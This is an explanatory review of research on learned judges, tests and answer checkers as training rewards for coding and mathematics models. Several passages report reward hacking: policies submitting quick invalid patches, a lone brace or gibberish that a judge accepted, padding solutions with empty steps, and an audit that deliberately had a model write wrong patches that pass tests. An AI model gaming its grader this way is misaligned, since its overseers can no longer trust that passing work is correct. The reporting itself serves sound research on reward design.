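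SWE-bench Verified also grades policies with the kind of tests that OpenAI criticised. If the judge led a policy to write sound patches that over-specific tests reject, the score would not reflect the improvement. The policies are also far from the strongest available. Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on the same benchmark, and the experiment doesn't show whether a judge like SWE-RM would help to train a model at that level.

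### Why a judge can pick well and teach badly

The two judges that Shum and colleagues found about equally good at picking the best of many attempts were early versions of SWE-RM. Training on judge A went smoothly, while training on judge B, which had a lower AUC and about three times the calibration error, collapsed. (The calibration error here sorts the scores into ten bands and averages the gap between the mean score in each band and the share of its attempts that passed.)

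Selecting the best of several attempts depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses every score. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a task and two are correct. A judge gives one correct attempt 0.9, the other 0.1, and all six wrong attempts 0.5. The judge works perfectly as a selector here, because the attempt it scores highest is correct, but its AUC on this group is 0.5, no better than random. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +2 for the first correct attempt, −2 for the second, and zero for the wrong ones. The update therefore pushes the policy away from one correct solution as strongly as it pulls it towards the other, and does not discourage the six wrong attempts.

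Selection also leaves the policy unchanged, so a bad score affects only one task. In training, a bad score changes what the policy produces next, and the same error can earn a reward again in later rounds.

The amount of training data also affected the two uses differently. The judge's ability to pick winning attempts improved little after about 25,000 examples, but its calibration and its ability to separate good attempts from bad ones kept improving up to 100,000. A developer who measured only how well the judge picks winners would have stopped collecting data too early.

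Judges A and B were each trained on 20,000 rollouts. A's rollouts came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure, while B's came only from Claude and one dataset, with four failures for every success. The weaker judge in the table was a third, trained on only 5,000 rollouts. Because A had both better AUC and better calibration than B, we can't tell from this comparison which advantage prevented the collapse.

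Shum and colleagues give separate mathematical arguments for AUC and calibration. For AUC, they point out that whenever a wrong attempt outscores a right one, that pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and a lower AUC means more such pairs. For calibration, they argue that if a score always equals the chance of success, training on scores gives the same expected update as training on true correctness. The second argument doesn't hold in general. If a judge gave every attempt at a task that task's average success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated, but every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Calibration is useful only if the judge can also tell attempts at the same task apart.

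### Replacing the tests in 2026

*Dockerless* (Wenhao Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a judge and tests (a different Zeng led the AceCoder work). Its judge, also called Dockerless, compares the bug report with the developers' own patch and writes two to four questions about what a correct fix must do. It then sends helper agents to search the repository for answers without running the code, and scores the new patch by the probability of a positive verdict.

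The researchers trained the same 9-billion-parameter policy on three rewards. The table also gives each judge's AUC on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Reward | Judge's AUC | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier, an older judge | 0.667 | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
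| Tests | – | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless came within 0.4 to 1.3 points of the tests on all three benchmarks, and the less accurate judge produced no gain on any of them. Shum and colleagues likewise found that a good judge roughly matches tests and that a high AUC is valuable. The SWE-bench Pro results are weak evidence either way, because no reward changed the policy much and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

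Unlike SWE-RM, Dockerless had the advantage of comparing against the developers' patch. But the policy trained on its scores had the disadvantage of practising in a bare environment without the projects' dependencies, while the policy trained on tests practised in full Docker environments. The small gap between the two policies may therefore come from the environments as much as from the reward. Dockerless also took about 180 seconds to score a rollout, longer than the tests did, but the rollout took 2,308 seconds on average.

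*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulated the environment too. Ordinary software handled searching and editing, but one language model predicted what the agent's programs would print, and another predicted the test report and gave a reward of 0 or 1. Both models had the developers' patch as a reference. Reinforcement learning in this setting raised a 32-billion-parameter policy from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 4-billion-parameter policy from 25.6% to 30.0%, as measured with real tests. These gains show that simulated feedback can work, but not how it compares with real tests, because the paper didn't train a matching policy with real tests as the reward.

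The main version of the judge wrote out its reasoning before predicting the test report, and training on it was stable. With a version that skipped the reasoning, the agent's rollouts became drastically shorter after step 20, as the agent learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the judge accepted. In a test of the two designs on equal data, reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. These judges gave only 0 or 1, with no graded scores to calibrate, so wrong verdicts alone can be enough to ruin a training run.

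### Adding a judge to the tests in 2026

Wu and colleagues used a hybrid reward without training a separate judge. The policy itself compared pairs of failed attempts at the same task and chose the one that had made more useful progress, with the developers' patch as a guide. Every pass received a reward of 1, and the failures received between −0.15 and +0.15 according to their ranking. This leaves a wide gap between passes and failures, where SWE-RM's reward allows them to meet. (HERO, a hybrid reward for mathematics, also scales the learned score separately for passes and failures.)

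A 14-billion-parameter policy reached 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified with this reward and 32.1% with tests alone, after 400 training steps. With 32 billion parameters and 270 steps, the scores were 35.5% and 34.4%. At 270 steps, the smaller policy scored 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% when failures were also ranked. Random scores of the same size gave 30.9%, so extra variation in the reward was not enough to explain the gain. Ranking the passes as well gave 33.1%, which suggests that nearly all the benefit came from telling failures apart. The benchmark would not have detected any improvement in the quality of code that already passed.

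In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in a simpler kind of training, in which the policy imitates selected rollouts. The policy achieved better final test results when a judge selected the rollouts using human-written criteria than when they were selected by test outcome alone.

Cui and colleagues compared a judge with a mechanical alternative by training a policy on three different rewards. The first was the final test results. The second was their own implementation of Han and colleagues' method, which adds scores from a judge that follows criteria written for each task. The third was a new reward that runs the tests after each change to the code and gives credit to steps that make more of them pass, with a smaller bonus for opening the relevant files.

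| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final test results | 58.2 | 33.9 |
| Final test results and a judge | 60.5 | 36.6 |
| Final test results and progress on the tests | 63.8 | 39.3 |

Training with the judge's reward beat training with final test results by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a gain similar to that of SWE-RM's hybrid. The progress reward, which uses no learned judge, more than doubled the gain on Verified and doubled it on Pro. Part of the difference comes from a different way of computing advantages, since Cui and colleagues' method scored 59.4 and 34.7 without the progress credit. They designed this method and implemented its rival, so an independent comparison could narrow the gap. Running the tests more often added only about two seconds to each rollout, because the extra runs took place in a second copy of the environment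 while the agent kept working.

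## Do learned judges beat answer checkers in mathematics?

Checking a mathematical answer takes less computation than testing a program, because the checker only compares two short expressions. When the answers are mostly plain numbers, policies trained with a learned judge have usually scored within two or three points of policies trained with a checker. Training with a judge has worked much better on some collections of problems whose answers can take many forms, such as formulas, sets and whole sentences.

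Many of the winning judges could read the reference answer, which CodeScaler and SWE-RM could not. A judge with the reference only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, instead of working out whether the solution is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

### How a checker compares two answers

After extracting the final answer, a rule-based checker strips the formatting from it and the reference answer and parses both into symbolic expressions. It then uses an algebra program to test whether the two are equal. The simplest checkers only compare strings.

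Correct answers can fail at any of these steps. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer lists the integers from 10 to 14 and then those from −2 to 2. The solution had the same ten integers in two boxes, with the smaller ones first. One checker rejected the solution because it compared the answers as lists, even though order doesn't matter in a set.

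Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rules also struggle to match equal quantities in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the algebra program did not recognise the reference answer, −4ni, as equal to the solution's −4in, where the i was typeset differently. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a reference answer can change the expression.

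A checker's recall is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Huang and colleagues measured both for three popular checkers, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four training sets. All three had precision above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the most challenging set. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so a checker that works well early in training may reject a larger share of correct answers as the model improves.

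### An audit of 750 answers

Tao and colleagues compared checkers with a reward model on 250 problems that are hard to check. Half were chosen mainly for their complicated answer formats, and the other half were problems a small model almost never solved. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers.

The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which scores mathematical solutions without seeing the reference answer. The researchers accepted every answer that scored above a cutoff. They also tested general-verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that compares an answer with the reference. Two of the rule-based checkers use Math-Verify, an open library from Hugging Face, and one of these is the version packaged with the training software verl.

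| Check | Sees the reference? | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's simpler checker | Yes | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | Yes | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Math-Verify, verl's version | Yes | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| general-verifier | Yes | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, cutoff 1 | No | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, cutoff 7 | No | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

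These percentages imply that about 387 of the 750 answers were correct. The best checker rejected about 122 of the correct ones and accepted no wrong answers. At the low cutoff, the reward model rejected only about 32 correct answers but accepted about 168 wrong ones. The checker made fewer mistakes overall, even on problems selected for being hard to check. At a cutoff of 7, the reward model had lower recall than the checker and still accepted almost a fifth of the wrong answers.

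The two versions of Math-Verify differ by 30 points in recall. Better parsing can evidently recover many correct answers without any learned judge.

### How HERO combines the two

The audit led Tao and colleagues to a hybrid reward called HERO, which Tao and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The checker first sorts a group of rollouts into accepted and rejected answers. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set:

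u = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest − lowest)

reward for a rejected answer = −α + 2αu

reward for an accepted answer = 1 − β + 2βu

The constants α and β are both 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 otherwise. With 0.1, rejected answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.9 and 1.1. The rescaling keeps every accepted answer above every rejected one, however large the reward model's raw scores are.

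Suppose that the checker accepts two of four rollouts:

| Rollout | Checker | Reward model's score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 6 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| B | Accepts | 2 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| C | Rejects | 5 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| D | Rejects | 1 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

The checker alone would give A and B an advantage of +1 each, and C and D −1 each. If C is a correct answer in an unusual format, HERO still makes the model less likely to produce it, but by a smaller step than the checker alone would. In a mixed group, HERO reduces the effect of the checker's mistakes but doesn't reverse it.

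If the checker rejects all four rollouts, it provides no training signal on its own. HERO then rescales the reward model's four scores together, which gives rewards of 0.1, −0.06, 0.06 and −0.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +1.21, −0.73, +0.73 and −1.21. The policy can then learn from a correct answer that the checker missed, but GRPO's division removes the limit that the narrow range placed on the reward model's influence.

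HERO's last step multiplies every reward in the group by a weight for the problem:

w = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−5(s − s̄)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that problem, and s̄ is its running average over training. For the four scores above, s is about 2.06. If s̄ is 1.5, the weight is about 1.91, and A's reward rises from 1.1 to 2.11. (These constants come from the paper's main text, while its appendix gives a range of 0.4 to 3 and a steepness of 6.)

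The paper's formula applies this weight to the reward, although the paper calls the step "advantage reweighting". Under the GRPO formula given earlier, a weight applied there would have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The weight can matter only if the software applies it after that division or skips the division. In the paper's experiments, adding the weight raised the average score on easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0.

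### What the trained policies scored

In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions and then trained it with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. They used three sets of 2,000 training problems, one with easy-to-check problems, one with hard-to-check problems, and one with half of each.

They then tested the policies on six benchmarks. A checker graded the four with easily checked answers, and GPT-4o, given the reference answers, graded the two with answers that are hard to check. The table gives the averages.

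| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
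| Mixed | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

When the training problems were easy to check, the checker trained a better policy than the reward model did. When they were hard to check, the reward model's policy scored 7.7 points higher on the easily checked tests, where the checker's policy ended slightly below its starting score. The checker's policy scored half a point higher on the hard-to-check tests. (The paper's text gives the checker's score on those tests as 47.4, but its table shows 54.2.) HERO had the highest average in every comparison.

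The 7.7-point lead is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers defined a problem as hard to check if a sampled answer to it failed the checker. An answer can fail because its format is unusual or because it is wrong, so this set may contain many problems that were difficult to solve but not hard to check.

Another result in the paper suggests that format mattered a great deal. The researchers trained a policy on the same problems with verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model prompted to compare each answer with the reference. That policy averaged 55.6 on the easily checked tests, 8.2 points more than the policy trained with the checker. HERO gained 9.4 points over the checker, so better comparison of final answers was enough to achieve most of that gain.

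Training with the reward model also gives identical scores, to the decimal, on the four easily checked tests whether the training problems are hard to check or mixed. Two separate runs are unlikely to match exactly, so one set of scores may be a copying error. In a separate analysis, training with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems cut accuracy on MATH500, one of the four tests, from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150. The table lists 79.6% on MATH500 for that setting, so the reward model's lead seems to depend on stopping training before accuracy collapses.

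With OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model, the reward model and the checker nearly tied. On the easily checked tests, the reward model led by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 points for the three training sets. HERO was 2.0 to 5.6 points ahead of whichever came second.

### Which parts of HERO mattered

Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from grading the rejected answers. Grading only those, and giving every accepted answer the same reward, raised the average on the easily checked tests from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-to-check score from 62.2 to 68.4. Wu and colleagues likewise found that ranking the failures gave nearly all the gain for software agents. A checker with high precision and low recall errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, so this result doesn't show whether the policy learned from near misses or from correct answers that the checker had missed.

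Keeping the two sets apart also mattered. When the researchers instead used a weighted sum of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score, the best of three weightings averaged 58.7 on the easily checked tests, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone.

A larger reward model added little. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with one of 72 billion raised the easily checked average from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowered the hard-to-check score from 73.2 to 71.4. Both hard-to-check scores appear to come from the 250-problem benchmark, where 1.8 points is four or five answers, so the drop could easily be chance.

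The smaller model was already fairly good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers computed its AUC separately for each problem's rollouts at one training step, using the checker's verdicts as the truth. The mean was 0.79 and the median was 0.92, but for about one problem in seven the AUC was close to chance.

### Earlier attempts to add a learned score

The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) described HERO's basic idea about a year earlier. Its reward combines a checker's verdict with a reward model's score. Every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one, and the reward model determines the order within each set. The developers used this reward with GRPO to train a family of language models for mathematics.

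A month later, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that nobody had shown whether such scores helped when added to a correctness reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems with several rewards and measured its accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.90% |
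| Correctness | 30.58% |
| Correctness and a score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correctness and a score for each step | 11.16% |
| Correctness and a bounded score for each step | 31.44% |

The score for the whole solution made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict correctness adds nothing when the true result is available. The raw step scores seriously harmed training, because the policy could collect more reward by writing more steps, including empty ones. Bounding the total reward from the steps prevented this and improved results by 0.86 points.

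These results conflict with HERO's less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues added the whole-solution score directly to the correctness reward, and Tao and colleagues also found almost no improvement when they tried weighted sums. The judges also differed. Gao's reward model started from the same small model as the policy, while HERO's was larger than its 4-billion-parameter policy and came from a project devoted to mathematics.

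### Judges that read the reference answer

A learned judge that sees the reference answer can replace the checker's rules for comparing answers. The Chinese company Moonshot trained such a reward model for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Training the reward model took about 800,000 examples for mathematics alone, according to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

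Su and colleagues needed far fewer. They trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, then used 160,000 of the judge's verdicts to train a smaller judge with 7 billion parameters. The smaller judge reads the reference answer and the last line of a solution and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. It can also give a soft score based on the probabilities of 1 and 0, just as SWE-RM bases its score on the probabilities of YES and NO.

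The preprint *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on school mathematics. The reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words and often mixed explanations with results. With one training algorithm, the policy scored 58.5 with rule-based rewards, 63.0 with binary verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 62.9 with the judge's soft scores. The soft scores were probably close to 0 or 1 for most mathematical answers, so they differed little from binary verdicts. On college questions from many subjects, where it is less clear whether an answer matches the reference, soft scores did better than binary verdicts in most comparisons.

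The rules in this experiment were a weak baseline because they only checked whether the solution contained the reference text, and a correct solution will seldom repeat a 40-word reference exactly. The judge was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the final test, although its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

The gap also depended on the amount of training data. With 60,000 problems, the policy trained with the rules scored 63.1 and the one trained with the judge scored 63.6. With 100,000, the judge's policy rose to 65.0 and the rules' policy fell to 51.7. Su and colleagues also tested policies trained on the college questions on five standard mathematics benchmarks. The judge's policy averaged 50.6 and the rules' policy averaged 49.6.

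Huang and colleagues tested whether adding a judge would improve on a much better checker, Math-Verify. The judge, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training, reviewed only the answers Math-Verify rejected, so it could not overturn correct acceptances. At the best checkpoint of each run, a Qwen2.5-7B policy averaged 55.0 on six benchmarks with the checker alone and 57.3 with the judge added. Training took about 26% longer with the judge.

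They then fine-tuned the judge to compare answers. Its average recall on the answers that the checker rejected rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the policy had learned to submit a single brace or a string of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. This reward hacking occurred even though the judge had access to the reference, and the judge's higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict better training.

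### When the answers are formulas

Aggarwal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the answer format matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three rewards on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR contains mathematics competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The Principia Collection contains 248,748 synthetic problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. All the judges saw the reference answer. The scores are averages over eight sets of test questions.

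| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

Replacing the checker with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, raised scores by 1.78 points on DeepScaleR and 15.5 points on Principia. Part of the Principia gain may come from the data, because GPT-OSS-120B also wrote those problems and supplied their reference answers by majority vote. But there was also a gain on the 2024 AIME, a competition with whole-number answers that are easy to grade. The policy trained on Principia with GPT-OSS-120B scored 22.71 there, compared with 5.52 for the one trained with Math-Verify.

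A weaker judge such as general-verifier can be a worse training reward than an answer checker. On 168 answers where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, general-verifier matched the human verdict 83% of the time and Math-Verify only 6%. Yet the policy trained on Principia with general-verifier finished below its starting score, while the one trained with Math-Verify improved a little. Reward hacking is a likely cause. When Huang and colleagues gave general-verifier wrong answers that opened with a phrase meant to mislead it, it accepted 22% of them.

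Aggarwal and colleagues also tested judges without the reference answers. Their judge had 32 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning and compared several rollouts at once. Whether or not it saw reference answers, it trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to higher average scores on five mathematics benchmarks than Math-Verify did. A judge that much larger can probably solve many of the problems itself. The researchers found that the method worked only when the judge was considerably more capable than the policy, which is hard to arrange when the policy is already among the strongest models available.

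## How often is the ground truth wrong, and can a model trained on it correct the errors?

The simplest explanation for the learned judges' wins is that the tests were faulty and the judges corrected them. DeepSeek's team built its 2024 reward model with this in mind. The explanation holds only if the tests are wrong often enough to harm training and a judge trained on their results doesn't repeat the errors. Audits published in 2026 leave little doubt that tests are often wrong. The harm to training has been smaller than the error rates suggest, and it seems to depend on whether the tests accept wrong programs or reject right ones.

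### Error rates in test suites

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches that pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and had it write up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. One patch applied the fix everywhere except inside two of the test functions.

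The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported the often-repeated figure that 25 to 28.5% of audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Rajan later compared each passing patch with the developers' fix and found that three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks counted as accepting a wrong solution had passed only with the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. Replacing the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised it to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. In R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

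A policy in training will earn rewards for wrong patches less often than these rates suggest, because its patches aren't usually designed to be wrong. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding agent. About 19% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as results in a different order, and a language model reviewing them judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. The rates in two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%.

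Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for tests that were too strict or too lenient in SWE-Gym, another collection of repository tasks. They had two language models examine each condition that the tests checked. When a condition looked too strict, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the bug report, and the researchers ran the tests on them. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on only 33.

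The tests also accepted many wrong patches. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before. This is much higher than Rajan's 6.9%, partly because Rajan counted only faults that showed up on cases in the bug report.

Test suites for short exercises have fewer tests and err mainly by accepting incorrect programs. MBPP has about three tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who led the SWE-Gym audit) took programs that passed those tests and ran them on MBPP+, a much larger set of generated tests. About 15% failed. Contest problems can also have few tests. *Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, reports that about 4,000 problems in the TACO collection have five or fewer.

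### Errors redrawn at each attempt and errors fixed to a task

Some errors vary from one attempt to the next, such as when a correct program times out on a slow machine. Others are specific to a task and recur. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs for a task, of which 50 are correct, 40 crash on an empty input list, and 10 fail on ordinary inputs. If the tests don't include an empty list, the 40 programs that crash on one will pass, and so will any later program with the same fault.

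Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when some rewards are wrong. Their result depends on one number:

J = TPR − FPR

TPR is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong output, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

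where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every quantity on the right is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The sign of J therefore sets the direction of learning. When J is above zero, wrong outputs die out. When it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and below zero the wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy went from rising to falling as J crossed zero.

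While J stays above zero, errors only slow learning. By their estimate, training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. A test suite that accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.65 (0.95 − 0.30), so under this theory it would eventually train as good a policy as perfect tests.

That prediction can fail when errors are fixed to a task. In the example above, the tests accept all 50 correct programs and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Training gradually removes the 10 programs that fail. After that, every wrong program the policy still writes passes, so FPR is 1 and J is zero. Learning stops while the policy is still writing programs that crash on an empty list. The formula allows for this because Rad and colleagues let the two rates change during training, but a J measured at the start would give a misleading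 forecast.

### An experiment with redrawn errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems to measure how much redrawn errors reduce performance. Each problem had three tests and 16 rollouts, so the results formed a grid with one row per rollout and one column per test. They flipped passes to failures and failures to passes in four patterns, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. The table gives the best validation score (the average share of tests passed) at an error rate of 10%, averaged over two to six training runs.

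| What the errors flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all rollouts | 0.893 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 |
| All of one rollout's results | 0.864 |
| Single results | 0.854 |

Flipping the whole grid did little harm because it reverses every advantage at once. At an error rate of p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it shrinks to 0.6 times but keeps the correct sign. Flipping the results of individual rollouts changes their ranking within the group, and GRPO depends on that ranking.

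In runs with higher rates of whole-grid errors, the policy's average score late in training was within one point of the error-free run at rates up to 20% and about two points below it at 30%. It fell sharply at 40% and above. Given the confidence intervals, the losses at the lower rates could be somewhat larger.

In two further runs, a language model replaced the test runner. It read each program and each test and predicted whether the program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it rose from the same starting score to an early peak of 0.704 and then declined. These runs can't show whether a judge can correct faulty tests, because the judges predicted the results of the existing tests, and a perfect prediction would have repeated any mistakes in them.

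### An experiment with fixed errors

Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial errors do not represent lasting blind spots in a check. Zhang studied such blind spots in an experiment on MBPP, and registered the main analyses before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the stronger MBPP+ tests, which number about 105 per task, as the reward. Each reward was used in five runs of 400 steps, with the same tasks and random seeds for both. Zhang then graded the models from both groups on 292 other tasks, using MBPP+ tests.

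The policies trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of those trained on the original tests. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but almost none of that difference showed up on new tasks.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests. About 48% were really wrong. The others failed because the tests were faulty, used inputs the task did not allow, or expected a different convention, or because the programs ran out of time or memory.

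The wrong programs did not become more common as training went on. Zhang extended the training to 800 steps with two other small models and again found no increase. The models had already written the same kinds of wrong program before training. Training with the weak tests seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected without introducing new ones. This fits the empty-list example, where the faulty programs persist but do not become dominant.

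The experiment had limited room to show a larger effect, because training added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and less than two on HumanEval+, the other held-out set. A gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of the benefit of training. The models were also small and the tasks short. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the check consistently accepted certain wrong answers. The results ranged from an early plateau to a complete collapse, depending on which errors it accepted.

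### What better tests add

The SWE-Gym audit led to a similar experiment with software agents. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy three times on each of several sets of 512 tasks. One set contained original tasks. Another contained tasks of matching difficulty from the audited data, where the researchers had removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. A third added new tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches. The researchers also tried the common shortcut of dropping the original tasks that the policy never solves and substituting others.

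| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without the never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with tests added | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Policies trained on the audited tasks scored higher than those trained on the original tasks, by 2.4 points on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Results varied by one to two points between runs of the same kind, but every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks on the average of the two benchmarks.

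The new tests made no clear difference. They caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches, so a more thorough set might do better. An improvement would also be hard to see on the benchmarks, because their own tests accept some wrong patches.

Removing the never-solved tasks didn't help on average, although 74% of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. These tasks waste computation but don't mislead the policy, because their groups produce no update. The harmful tasks are those that some rollouts pass for the wrong reason. One such task is to add a warning about outdated usage. The bug report doesn't give the wording, but the tests require the developers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because their wording was different, so training favoured the wording over the fix. Faulty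 tasks of this kind made up about 17% of the original set and supplied about 20% of the groups that produced an update.

The evidence from contest problems is more favourable to extra tests. Ye and colleagues used language models to write programs that generate test inputs, and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. When training sets had too few tests, adding these raised scores by an average of 3 to 5% across three programming benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues write that the Arctic-SWE project also reported gains from stronger tests, in single runs on 4,889 repository tasks that had loose tests.

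Tests added to block wrong patches can also reject correct ones if nobody checks the tests. In Rajan's experiments, 62% of the tests that language models wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the developers' correct fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar problem with SWE-ABS, a method for strengthening tests. The SWE-ABS developers checked all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the reference fix. They then revised or removed those tests.

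### How a judge can be more accurate than its labels

GRPO compares attempts at one task using only that task's tests, but a judge learns from thousands of tasks together. If the tests for many other tasks include an empty list, programs that crash on empty lists will have failed those tests. The judge can learn to recognise the fault and give a lower score to the 40 programs in the example, even though they passed their own task's tests.

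The effect on training could be large. If all 100 programs formed one group, the tests would give an advantage of +0.33 to each of the 90 that pass, including the 40 faulty ones, and −3 to each of the 10 that fail. Suppose a judge instead scores the correct programs 0.9, the 40 that crash on an empty list 0.5, and the 10 that fail the tests 0.1. The advantages become about +0.90, −0.60 and −2.11, so the policy learns to avoid the crash.

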